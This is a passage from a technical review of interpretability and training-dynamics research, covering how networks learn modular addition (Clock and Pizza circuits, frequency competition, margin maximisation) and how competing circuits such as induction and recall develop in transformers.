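They trained 150 more networks from other seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same dominant frequency. For 82% of the frequencies in these 100 networks, the approximation errors were below 10%.

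When Yip and colleagues fitted the main network's complete logits, the Clock formula did better (R² = 0.98) than the Pizza formula (R² = 0.86), even though the network had constant attention. Weaker secondary frequencies explained this result. A neuron's second-strongest frequency was usually double its main one and contributed a term of the form −cos(w(a − b)) × cos w(a + b − c), the same form as an accompanying pizza. This term is largest exactly where Pizza's main signal vanishes.

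Suppose the correction has 0.3 times the strength of the main term. The factor multiplying cos w(a + b − c) then ranges from 0.3 to 0.72, instead of from 0 to 1. The logits depend much less on a − b, so they look more like Clock's. A network can therefore average its inputs and double the angle, as Pizza does, and still produce logits close to Clock's. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, they presumably removed most of this correction, which would explain why they found such a clear Pizza pattern.

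### Remainders and approximate cosets

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 determine a number modulo 12. For example, 8 + 6 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 4. The first remainder restricts the answer to {2, 5, 8, 11} and the second to {2, 6, 10}, and only 2 is in both sets. Mathematicians call these sets cosets.

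Modulo 66, a neuron whose response is a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it responds equally to all members of a coset, such as 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, which is prime, the wave almost repeats every six numbers, because moving six places changes its phase by only 1/67 of a turn. The neuron therefore responds similarly to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency contributes higher logits to an approximate coset that contains the correct answer, and the summed logits are highest for the number that all these approximate cosets share.

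They also calculated how many frequencies this strategy needs. Suppose a network adds Clock logits of equal strength at m randomly chosen frequencies, so the correct answer's total is m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer is more than δm behind if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, six frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct answer leads by a quarter of its total, and for p = 590 nine are enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the researchers found that logarithmic curves closely fitted the frequency counts in trained Clock, Pizza and MLP networks.

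The case for a shared strategy is strongest here because it rests on a prediction that could have failed. The claim that neurons respond to approximate cosets is less informative, because it is true of any neuron that responds to its inputs as a single wave. Modulo 66, all the architectures preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, which provides some further support for a shared strategy.

The account is also part of a dispute about other groups. A group is a set with an operation that can be undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, combined by doing one shuffle after another. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposes that networks represent each element g by a matrix R(g), multiply the matrices for the inputs a and b, and score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of R(a)R(b)R(c⁻¹). For modular addition, R(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace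 is twice the Clock logit.

Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets. One coset contains all the shuffles that put a particular card on top. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that networks generally multiply matrices. They conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for all groups, but they tested only modular addition.

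The weights alone may not show which of the two accounts is correct. A function that depends only on which card is on top can be written as a constant plus entries from a single kind of representation matrix, so finding this kind of matrix in a neuron's weights is compatible with both.

### Does "different mechanism" depend on the level of description?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock does not occur naturally. They observe that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is a sum of two waves, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If φ = φ′ in each neuron, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency form a two-dimensional disc, as in Pizza. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. Neither case gives the circle that Clock would produce.

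The researchers downloaded a Clock network from the original study and found the disc there too, with two directions explaining over 99% of the variance at the frequency they examined. They also trained hundreds of networks and found very similar phase distributions with normal and constant attention, with φ and φ′ mostly close to equal. Only MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side formed the torus.

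This is strong evidence against a pure Clock in the MLP's inputs, but it doesn't explain the difference in gradients. The two findings can both be true because the disc shows where the real inputs fall, while gradients show how the network would respond if an embedding moved to a position that no number occupies. With normal attention, such a move can also change the attention weights. An analysis of only the high-variance directions could also be incomplete, because beliefs can occupy directions with very little variance.

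| What one compares | Clock and Pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same |
| Embeddings | Circles in both |
| Inputs to first-layer neurons | Nearly the same disc, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Response to changing one embedding | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Overall strategy | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |

A prediction about mechanism therefore has to specify which of these levels it concerns. Periodic embeddings are much easier to predict than the steps that combine them. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) restricted most of a transformer's weights to two or three values and still found periodic embeddings and logits, but could not determine which algorithm the network used.

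### Ranking Clock against Pizza

Clock and Pizza give the same answers, so optimal prediction and a posterior over functions cannot rank one above the other. Program length and the LLC could in principle rank them.

No published work appears to compare the LLCs of Clock and Pizza. Yip and colleagues come closest to measuring description length, because they judged their explanation by how much computation it saves in proving a bound on the MLP's error, but they applied this test only to Pizza.

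A fair LLC comparison would need networks of the same architecture. Researchers could train many networks near the boundary between Pizza and Clock and match them by loss and number of frequencies. They would also need to include weight decay in the loss. Without it, a network that gets every training sum right can keep lowering its next-token loss by making its weights larger, so there is no minimum to sample around. If the LLCs differed, researchers could test whether the difference matters by measuring the share of runs that ended at each algorithm.

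### Maximum margin as an ideal criterion

Margin maximisation is another idealised criterion, and it makes a much more specific prediction about features. A network's margin on a sum is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. Its overall margin is the smallest of these over all sums, with the weights scaled to a fixed size. If scaling up the weights multiplies all of a network's logits by the same factor, the margin at the global minimum of the loss approaches the largest possible value as the penalty on weight size shrinks to zero.

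Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out the solution with the largest margin for a simplified network. It has one hidden layer, a separate input for each number and neurons that square their input. Each neuron contributes

(u_a + v_b)² × w_c

to the logit of c, where u, v and w are lists of p learned weights. The researchers proved that, for a prime p greater than 2 and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every maximum-margin solution has two properties. Each active neuron's three lists are waves of a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

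Squaring u_a + v_b produces the term 2u_a v_b, and the product of two waves contains a wave in a + b. A neuron's average margin is proportional to the product of its three waves' strengths at each frequency, summed over frequencies. If the squares of all the strengths must add up to 1, this sum is at most (1/√3)³ = 0.19 for a neuron with one frequency. Dividing the strength equally between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/√6)³ = 0.14, so a neuron achieves a larger margin by using only one.

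Using many frequencies helps the network as a whole separate the correct answer from wrong ones. For p = 59, a network that uses only frequency 1 gives the correct answer a logit of 1 and the nearest wrong answer 0.994, a gap of only 0.006. If the network splits the same total strength equally among all 29 frequencies, the correct answer still has a logit of 1, but every wrong answer has −0.017.

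The solution also combines features of Clock and Pizza. Each neuron adds its inputs before applying a nonlinear function, as in Pizza, but the network's margin is the same on every sum, as in Clock. This is possible because the phases of u and v can differ. If they were equal in every neuron, the logits would contain the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), which is zero for 8 + 2 at frequency 1. Constant attention in a transformer largely forces the phases to be equal, because both numbers pass through the same weights.

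When Morwani and colleagues trained this kind of network by gradient descent, its margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost every neuron had a single frequency. In a network with ReLU neurons and an ordinary weight penalty, a typical neuron had about 90% of its embedding power in one frequency. They also proved a similar result, in which each neuron uses one kind of representation matrix, for other groups, including the shuffles of up to five cards.

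This is an unusually detailed success for an idealised criterion, because many other weight settings solve the task without a clean wave structure. But the theorem describes the global minimum, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training will not necessarily find waves just because they can represent modular addition. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain every possible sum.

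The prediction that a network uses every available frequency does not hold for transformers. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) also describes a simple network that uses all of them, but most of Yip and colleagues' transformers used only three to five of the 29 available.

Part of the difference may come from how one measures the size of the weights. The theorem uses the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes. Each neuron's output also grows with the cube of its size, so spreading the same output over more neurons leaves this sum unchanged. Ordinary weight decay uses the sum of squares instead. Replacing one neuron with four half its size then keeps the penalty the same but halves the output, so producing the same output with more neurons, and with them more frequencies, increases the penalty. Weight decay also removes unneeded frequencies late in training in the two-layer networks of *On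 the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number did use about p/2 frequencies. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding greatly reduced the number. They do not know why, and ask whether the training dynamics differ between the two cases.

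## How training picks frequencies in modular addition

Multiplying every number by the same constant preserves sums, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). This limits what any ideal theory can predict about the frequencies a network will use.

If a network adds correctly modulo 7, so does a second network that gives each number a the input weights that 2a has in the first, and each answer c the output weights that 2c has. Given a and b, the second network does what the first does with 2a and 2b, so its highest logit goes to the c for which 2c = 2a + 2b modulo 7, which is the right answer. The numbers now go twice round a circle that they went round once in the first network, so frequency 1 becomes 2. Frequency 2 becomes 4, which is the same circle as 3 in the opposite direction, and frequency 3 becomes 6, which is likewise the same as 1. When the modulus is prime, there is a multiplier that turns any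 given frequency into any other.

### A tie that the posterior cannot break

Suppose the training data contain every pair and the prior treats all tokens alike, as independent Gaussian weights do. The rearranged network then has the same loss, prior density and LLC as the original, because the weights have only changed places. The posterior must therefore give every frequency the same probability of appearing. It can still favour waves over other solutions, and some combinations of frequencies over others. For p = 59, for example, no multiplier turns the pair 1 and 2 into the pair 1 and 3, so the two pairs can have different probabilities.

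Training has the same symmetry. Gradient descent and Adam apply one rule to every token's weights, so rearranging the starting weights among tokens rearranges the trained weights in the same way. Over many seeds, each frequency should appear equally often, as the posterior predicts. In a single run, however, the starting weights are not symmetric across frequencies, and a theory that ignores them cannot predict better than chance which frequencies the network will learn.

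The argument works only when p is prime. Modulo 66, no rearrangement turns a frequency that gives exact cosets into one that does not, so the argument does not rule out the preference McCracken and colleagues observed.

A random training split also weakens the tie between frequencies. If the pair (3, 5) is in the training set, the doubled pair (6, 10) may not be, so one frequency may fit a particular split slightly better than another. The frequencies are tied only on average over splits. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* estimates the effect on the gradient early in training. This effect averages to zero over random splits, and the bound on its variance is proportional to (1 − ρ + α)/ρ, where ρ is the share of pairs used for training and α is the share with wrong labels. With correct labels, this factor is 0 when training uses all the pairs, 0.25 when it uses 80% of them and 2.3 when it uses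 30%.

The way the inputs encode the numbers can break the tie between frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a small network that added modulo 20, with each number encoded as a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. The pattern combined waves of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The estimated wait before the network learns a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength, so half the strength means eight times the wait, other things being equal. Most studies give each number its own input, which makes all the strengths equal and restores the tie.

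### How the phases align

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studies how a network with one hidden layer learns. Each neuron adds its input weights for a and b, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by its output weights. The researchers trained 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs for p = 23. After training, every neuron's input weights formed a single wave, and its output weights formed a wave of the same frequency. The output wave's phase ψ was twice the input wave's phase φ.

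This doubling follows from the task. A neuron that squares its input cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) produces a signal containing a wave with angle w(a + b) + 2φ. The output wave supports the right answer most strongly when its phase ψ is also 2φ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the neuron is from that match.

Random starting weights contain every frequency, each with its own input strength α, output strength β and misalignment D. As long as the weights are very small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, and each frequency in each neuron changes as if the others were absent:

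dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

(The published version of the third equation has a minus sign before α²/β, but the equations for the two separate phases imply a plus.)

The third line moves D towards zero. The first two make the wave grow if D is less than 90° and shrink if it is more. Together, the three lines keep α²β sin D constant, so the phases can only align as the wave grows. Little growth is needed, so they align while the weights are still small. If α and β start equal, doubling β cuts sin D to a fourteenth of its starting value, reducing a misalignment of 90° to about 4°.

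At this stage, lowering the loss is approximately the same as raising the network's average margin. This helps explain why training moves the network towards the single-frequency neurons that Morwani and colleagues derived from margin maximisation.

### A race inside each neuron

Growth drives α towards √2 β, and once the phases align the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². A toy version without the constant shows why one frequency ends up dominating a neuron. Two strengths follow da/dt = a², starting at 0.010 and 0.012. A strength that starts at a₀ follows a(t) = a₀/(1 − a₀t), which becomes infinite at time 1/a₀.

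| Time | Start at 0.010 | Start at 0.012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 6 |
| 83 | 0.059 | 3.000 | 51 |

The second strength would become infinite at time 83.3 and the first at time 100, so a 20% larger starting value determines which one dominates. In a real network, the strengths stay finite because the equation stops applying once the weights are large enough to affect the predictions.

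The researchers call a frequency's starting strengths and misalignment its "lottery ticket". Their proofs cover only special starting weights. The main theorems assume that each neuron starts with one frequency, so frequencies cannot compete. An extension starts each neuron with all frequencies at equal strength. It shows that the frequency with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate when p is large. For unequal strengths, the evidence comes from simulations, in which frequencies that started stronger and better aligned were larger after 10,000 steps.

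The equations also show how much a better alignment is worth. Solving them for α = β gives the wait before a frequency takes off, compared with an aligned frequency of the same strength:

| Starting misalignment | Relative wait |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 150° | 1.97 |

A frequency that starts 90° out of alignment therefore needs to be only about 21% stronger to match an aligned one. Beyond 90°, the extra strength needed rises steeply because the wave shrinks before it grows.

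Frequencies compete separately within each neuron, and which one wins varies randomly between neurons, so the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies available for p = 23. If each neuron's frequency were an independent random draw, the chance of missing even one frequency would be less than one in 10²⁰. The theory explains why a neuron has one frequency, but not why Yip and colleagues' transformers mostly used only three to five of the 29 available.

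The equations also assume neurons that square their input, while the main experiments used ReLU. Replacing ReLU with squaring after training left the accuracy at 100%, which suggests that the two functions use the learned waves in similar ways. Training with squaring was often unstable, however, because a few neurons that started out well aligned outgrew the rest. With ReLU, some of a neuron's strength also goes to multiples of its main frequency.

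### Deriving the waves from the data

The analysis so far starts by splitting the weights into waves, which assumes that waves are the right components. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data. Its key statistic is a table, for each first number x, of the probabilities of every combination of second number y and answer z. With complete and correct data, z is always y + x, so the table describes a shift by x places.

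When the weights are small, the most important part of the gradient depends on the data through these shifts. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so the gradient does not transfer strength between frequencies. Waves are the patterns that every shift preserves in this way, and they can be found from the tables without examining a trained network. The researchers applied the same method to XOR, an operation on binary digits, and observed the frequencies it predicted.

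They also included weight decay. In the toy race, decay at rate λ changes the equation to da/dt = a² − λa, so a strength grows only if it starts above λ. If λ is 0.011, the strength that starts at 0.010 decays to zero. The one that starts at 0.012 still blows up, but at time 226 instead of 83.3 without decay.

To test this, the researchers trained networks on 80% of the pairs, with random labels for a tenth of the training examples.

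| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fitted all training labels, 0% on test pairs |
| 0.0001 | Nearly 100% on correct, random and test labels |
| 0.0005 | Generalised well and forgot the random labels |
| 0.001 | Did not converge |

Weight decay shrank most neurons almost to zero, and the few that grew had one clearly dominant frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, weight decay also removed unneeded frequencies from a network that had memorised its training data, and accuracy on new pairs improved as this happened.

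### Greedy matching from very small weights

Neither theory follows training to the end. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) does so for a simpler network, in which each hidden unit multiplies three complex weights, one for a, one for b and one for the possible answer. The network trains on all pairs by gradient flow with squared error, and the result holds in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero.

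Every combination of a unit and a frequency has an "activation clock", the time at which that unit would take off at that frequency if nothing else were happening. The starting weights determine all the clocks. Yarotsky and colleagues prove that training goes through them from earliest to latest and accepts a combination only if both its unit and its frequency are still free. Here is an invented example with three units:

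| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Unit B | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Unit C | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Unit A takes frequency 1 at time 4. Unit B would have taken the same frequency at time 5, but unit A has already removed that part of the error, so B takes frequency 2 at time 6. Unit C would have reached both frequencies only after they were taken, so it takes frequency 3 at time 11. An accepted match does not reset the clocks of the combinations that are still free.

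In networks of two linear layers, the starting weights matter less as they get smaller, because growth is exponential. With da/dt = a, starts of 0.010 and 0.012 reach 1 at times 4.61 and 4.42, and starts ten times smaller take 6.91 and 6.73. The gap stays the same while the wait grows, so any difference in growth rates set by the data decides the order once the starts are small enough. With da/dt = a², starts of 0.0010 and 0.0012 blow up at times 1,000 and 833, and the proportional gap is the same as for starts ten times larger. The data give all frequencies in modular addition the same growth rate, so Yarotsky and colleagues find that the frequencies grow in a random order even as the starting weights shrink towards zero.

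The loss curve is much more predictable than the order in which the network learns frequencies. If a large network has as many units as frequencies, the share of frequencies it hasn't yet learned is close to 1/(1 + s), where s is the average number of clocks per unit that have run out. For p = 128 and starting weights of scale 0.005, the paper's approximate formula implies that the loss falls from 80% to 20% of its initial value between times 11.2 and 14.2. The simulated loss followed the predicted curve closely. Someone who doesn't know the seed can therefore predict when the network will learn, but not which frequencies it will learn first.

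The proof depends on the weights being complex. With real weights, each frequency combines a cosine and a sine, and no single unit can represent both. Yarotsky and colleagues show that an exact representation takes three units, and they conjecture that training adds these in stages, with the stages of different frequencies interleaved. In a run with p = 5, each of the two non-zero frequencies went through three stages, which reduced the loss by about 10%, 20% and 10% of its initial value.

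### Forecasting the winner

These results suggest that we can predict which frequency a single neuron will learn by splitting its starting input and output weights into waves, reading off α, β and D for each frequency, and calculating when each would take off. The earliest should become dominant. In some cases, two frequencies will take off at such similar times that small errors in the equations could reverse the result. For example, an aligned frequency that starts at 0.010 and one that starts at 0.012 but is 90° out of alignment have waits within 1% of each other. The equations also describe gradient flow, whereas Adam rescales the steps and may change the growth rates.

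Predicting which frequencies a whole network will learn is harder. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) attempted it in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, using networks with trainable embeddings and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, without attention. Only three to five frequencies survived training. They measured each frequency's signal, its squared strength in the starting embedding, then trained the network 50 times from each of 10 starting embeddings, with new random weights elsewhere and new random data. A frequency's starting signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived.

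They also changed the signal directly. A frequency they made much stronger than the others survived in nearly every run, and one they made much weaker rarely survived. This shows that starting strength causally affects which frequencies survive. In another test, they gave two frequencies a substantial signal and the rest almost none. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the others instead of keeping the weaker one, and they could not explain why.

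Ding and colleagues then used a linear classifier to separate surviving from dying frequencies, based on each frequency's starting signal and that signal's rate of change at the fourth training step. It was 83.8% accurate. With p = 59 and three to five survivors out of 29, predicting that every frequency will die is right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the test included similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors. The perturbation experiments are better evidence that the starting weights can be used to predict which frequencies survive.

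### From two layers to attention

Trainable embeddings may explain why these networks keep so few frequencies. In the network with 512 neurons, each neuron had its own input weights for every number, so frequencies competed separately within each neuron. A trainable embedding is shared, so a frequency that is strong in it starts with an advantage in every neuron, and as neurons adopt that frequency they strengthen it further in the embedding. Frequencies would then compete across the whole network. This would fit the finding of McCracken and colleagues that adding a trainable embedding greatly reduces the number of frequencies, but none of these studies isolates the effect.

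A transformer with constant attention closely resembles such a network, because it passes the sum of two embeddings to an MLP. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained a simplified version with two-dimensional embeddings on addition modulo 17. Across four weight decay settings, with 100 random starts each, the embeddings formed a circle in 0, 1, 12 and 18 runs, and more often formed a perfect or imperfect grid. Networks with circles generalised better on average, with 60% to 77% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 18% to 52% for the others. In an embedding this small, the starting weights can determine whether a circle forms at all, which is a bigger difference than a change of frequency.

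Muşat reproduced these shapes in a simulation of 17 particles. Sums with the same answer attracted each other, sums with different answers repelled each other, and a third force lined up sums with the same answer along rays from the centre. With his default settings, 17 of 100 simulations formed circles, and doubling the third force raised the number to 56. He chose the forces by reasoning about the gradients instead of deriving them exactly, so the match supports his account but doesn't prove it.

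There is good evidence that networks with trainable attention end up with waves. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports them in one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads, trained to add three numbers modulo 61 and five numbers modulo 17. Moisescu-Pareja et al. and McCracken et al. found similarities across architectures that also support this conclusion. But similar final representations do not show that the frequencies competed in the same way during training. Trainable attention makes the weight on each number depend on the embeddings, and the query and key matrices have their own initial weights, so a frequency's growth may depend on quantities that the two-layer equations leave out.

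The symmetry argument carries over unchanged, as long as the network treats all numbers alike at the start. It also provides a control for further experiments. Researchers could train a transformer, then train it again with each number a given the starting weights that 2a had in the first run and each training pair (2a, 2b) replaced by (a, b). With the data in the same order, every surviving frequency should double, apart from rounding errors. They could then strengthen one frequency in the starting embedding, as Ding and colleagues did, and redraw only the attention weights between runs. If that frequency nearly always survived, the embedding would be enough for a forecast, but if its survival varied from run to run, the forecast would also need the attention weights.

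## Circuits that compete or help each other during training

In modular addition, a frequency that grows early can prevent others from developing, but a network that learns a different set of frequencies still gets the same sums right. In other tasks, the competing circuits work in different ways, and the one that forms first can affect how the trained network handles unfamiliar inputs.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

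Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. Each token stands for one rearrangement, after which the model has to give the new order.

Suppose three cards start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two cards gives BAC, swapping the last two then gives BCA, moving the first card to the end gives CAB, and swapping the first two again gives ACB. A transformer that updated the order one action at a time would need a layer for every action, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model did this.

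A network using the associative algorithm combines neighbouring actions first. The first two actions together move the first card to the end, and the last two together exchange the first and third cards. Combining these results turns ABC into BCA and then ACB. Each layer doubles the number of actions covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions.

The parity-associative algorithm first computes the parity of the whole rearrangement, which is whether it amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps. Moving the first card to the end takes two swaps, so that action is even. The other three actions are odd, so the total is odd, which rules out ABC, BCA and CAB. The network then finds the missing information by combining neighbouring actions, as before. If it works out that B is last, for example, only ACB is left. Attention can compute the parity in a few layers because parity depends on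 how many actions are odd and not on their order.

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first action of a sequence and then, at one layer, restored the original activations for a stretch at the beginning. In deeper layers they had to restore an exponentially longer stretch to get the original answer back, which fits a span that doubles with each layer. Some networks also had a region in the middle layers where restoring the stretch brought back part of the original answer but left the parity wrong. In these networks, the parity had already reached the last position. Other measurements divided the networks in the same way:

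| | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Where a linear classifier can read the parity | Last layer or nowhere | From early layers on |
| Share of sequence lengths at which the most parity-sensitive head clearly favours odd actions (three objects) | 3% | 90% |
| Course of training | Parity and order improve together | Parity first, then order |
| Sequences that are too long | Parity and order fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer |

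Li and colleagues caution that a network could show all these signs and still compute something more complicated. Associative networks usually handled longer sequences and reached a lower loss. In a separate experiment, five GPT-2 networks trained on gradually longer sequences all learned to track 25 actions perfectly. When tested on 50 actions, the associative networks still succeeded, but the parity-associative ones did not.

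Which algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly on its size:

| Network before training on the three-object task | Usual result |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with random or pre-trained weights | About half of each |
| Pythia, pre-trained on text | Associative |
| Pythia, random weights | Parity-associative |
| GPT-2 or Pythia, random weights, then trained to predict parity | Parity-associative |
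| Pythia, pre-trained on text, then trained to predict parity | Parity-associative |
| GPT-2 or Pythia, random weights, then trained on sequences with recurring topics | Associative |

The sequences with topics used the same six rearrangement tokens, but some tokens tended to occur together. Training first on completely random tokens had no effect, so training to predict tokens is not enough by itself to favour the associative algorithm. Networks that differed only in the order of their training data also sometimes learned different algorithms.

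The parity experiment is the clearest case of early learning influencing later learning. The final task and its data were the same with and without the parity stage, so a posterior for that task with a fixed prior would give the two algorithms the same odds in both cases. The parity-associative networks might have switched to the other algorithm after much longer training, since it reached a lower loss.

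### Induction and recall on a few coordinates

A network may also be able to produce an answer either by copying it from the prompt or by recalling it from its weights. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study these two methods in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, using sequences of token pairs in which common tokens have a usual partner. If *a* usually goes with *b*, both methods give *b* after "ab gh a". If the prompt pairs *a* with *x* instead, or the query is a new token, only copying gives the right answer.

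Their theory uses symmetry to reduce training to a few coordinates, much as a symmetry ties the frequencies in modular addition. Exchanging one pair of partners for another, or moving a pair to a different position, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The average gradient has the same symmetries. If the weights start with a structure that respects them, gradient descent preserves that structure at every step, so the weights stay on an invariant manifold, which is a set of weight settings that training never leaves.

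For a transformer with two layers of one attention head each and no MLP, this manifold has 28 dimensions. During training, most of the change was along four of them:

| Coordinate | What it strengthens |
|---|---|
| α | The first layer attends to the previous token |
| β | The second layer looks for a position whose previous token matches the current one |
| γ | The output copies the token at that position |
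| δ | The output gives the usual partner of the current token |

The first three make up an induction circuit and are useful only together, whereas δ works alone. It also grew first. Once it had, the common pairs no longer produced any error from which the induction circuit could learn. Musat and colleagues prove that the circuit's gradient then shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r)v

of its former size, where r is the share of queries with rare tokens and v is the share of common queries that depart from the usual partner. If r is 0.2 and v is 0.1, the circuit gets 28% of the gradient it would otherwise have had. If both are zero, it gets essentially none. Repetition in the prompt has the opposite effect, because a relevant pair that occurs three times triples the gradient, provided the prompt contains many other pairs. Earlier experiments had found that rare tokens, variable partners and repetition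 all favour copying from the prompt, and these two results give a reason.

When the researchers forced the weights back onto the four coordinates after every training step, the learning curves closely matched those of ordinary training. The proof assumes fixed value and output matrices in the attention heads, perpendicular embeddings and gradients averaged over all possible data. It shows that a network that starts on the manifold stays there. The trained networks approached the manifold in the experiments, but the proof does not show that networks starting elsewhere will do so.

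### A choice between identical functions

With three layers, a transformer can build the same induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three solve the task, so the data doesn't favour any of them. Musat and colleagues varied the starting strength of two matching coordinates, one in the 1–2 circuit and one in the 2–3 circuit, and recorded which circuit won.

The initial strength of a circuit's own parts predicted success for the 2–3 circuit but not for the others. The 1–3 circuit benefited from a strong start for the 1–2 coordinate, which it does not use. The 1–2 circuit needed a strong start for both coordinates, including the one that belongs to its competitor.

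Shared parts may explain this pattern. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both need layer 1 to attend to the previous token, so growth in one can help the other. The 2–3 circuit conflicts with both because it needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token instead. Musat and colleagues suggest that a strong start for the 2–3 circuit suppresses the 1–3 circuit, which allows the 1–2 circuit to develop, and their training curves from 12 seeds appear to support this. A forecast from starting weights therefore has to include how the circuits interact as well as how strong each one is.

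### A shared second layer

One circuit can depend on another that later replaces it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and a third without a label, which was always the same character as one of the first two, usually in a different image. Each of the 12,800 characters had a fixed label, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training.

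The network first learned to copy labels from the prompt. With longer training, it moved to a hybrid strategy, in which it recalled the query's usual label but gave it only if it appeared in the prompt. To find out which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the network mostly gave the swapped label, and by the end it gave the usual one. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

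In both strategies, the second layer finds the label that matches the query and copies it to the output. The first layer supplies what the second layer matches against. In the copying strategy, the first layer attaches the preceding image to each label. In the hybrid strategy, it attends to the label itself, and Singh and colleagues believe that it then adds a typical image for that label. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network from after the initial plateau barely changed their behaviour, but freezing the first layer stopped the network from changing strategy.

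To test whether the shared layer helps copying to develop, the researchers trained a new network with labels reassigned at random in every prompt, so that only copying could work. It made little progress, but it learned quickly when they gave it the first network's second layer from the end of training. That layer could have kept something from the first network's copying phase, so they repeated the test with the second layer of a network whose data had allowed only the hybrid strategy. This layer also helped, but only when they took it from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Copying was therefore easier to learn on data that also allowed the strategy that would replace it.

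The hybrid strategy can also block copying. When the researchers switched the hybrid-only network to the original data early in its training, copying still appeared for a while, but it never appeared when they switched the network late.

Singh and colleagues wrote down a small model with both effects. Replacing its vectors with single numbers and setting every target to 1 gives the loss

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ](1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

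Here a is the first-layer part for copying, d is the one for the hybrid strategy, and b and c are the shared parts. The last term penalises having a and d at once. If a is still zero, gradient descent increases it at the rate

2bc(1 − dbc)²

| b and c | d | Growth of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Copying grows slowly until the shared parts are in place, then quickly. It does not grow at all if the hybrid strategy is complete. In the full model, d is a longer vector than a and takes longer to learn, which gives copying time to appear. When μ is positive, copying never brings the loss to zero, so d eventually takes over.

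If μ = 0, the strategy that forms first should stay. The researchers reasoned that copying was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different images of the same character. When they made the two images identical, copying persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. In Wurgaft and colleagues' loss-complexity formula, copying comes first because it is simpler, but here it also comes first because another strategy helped build its second layer.

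### Learning at different speeds

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains a similar choice without relying on parts shared between circuits. The task has K items, each with a random label of plus or minus. Each prompt lists N items with their labels and then repeats one of them, whose label the network must give. A one-layer transformer memorised the labels when K was well below 10,000 and copied them from the prompt when K was well above that.

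They model the transformer as two independent circuits whose outputs add up. The MLP memorises. Attention copies, with a strength that depends on how sharply it picks out the matching item (β) and how much weight the copied label gets (w). Early in training, these grow according to

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β

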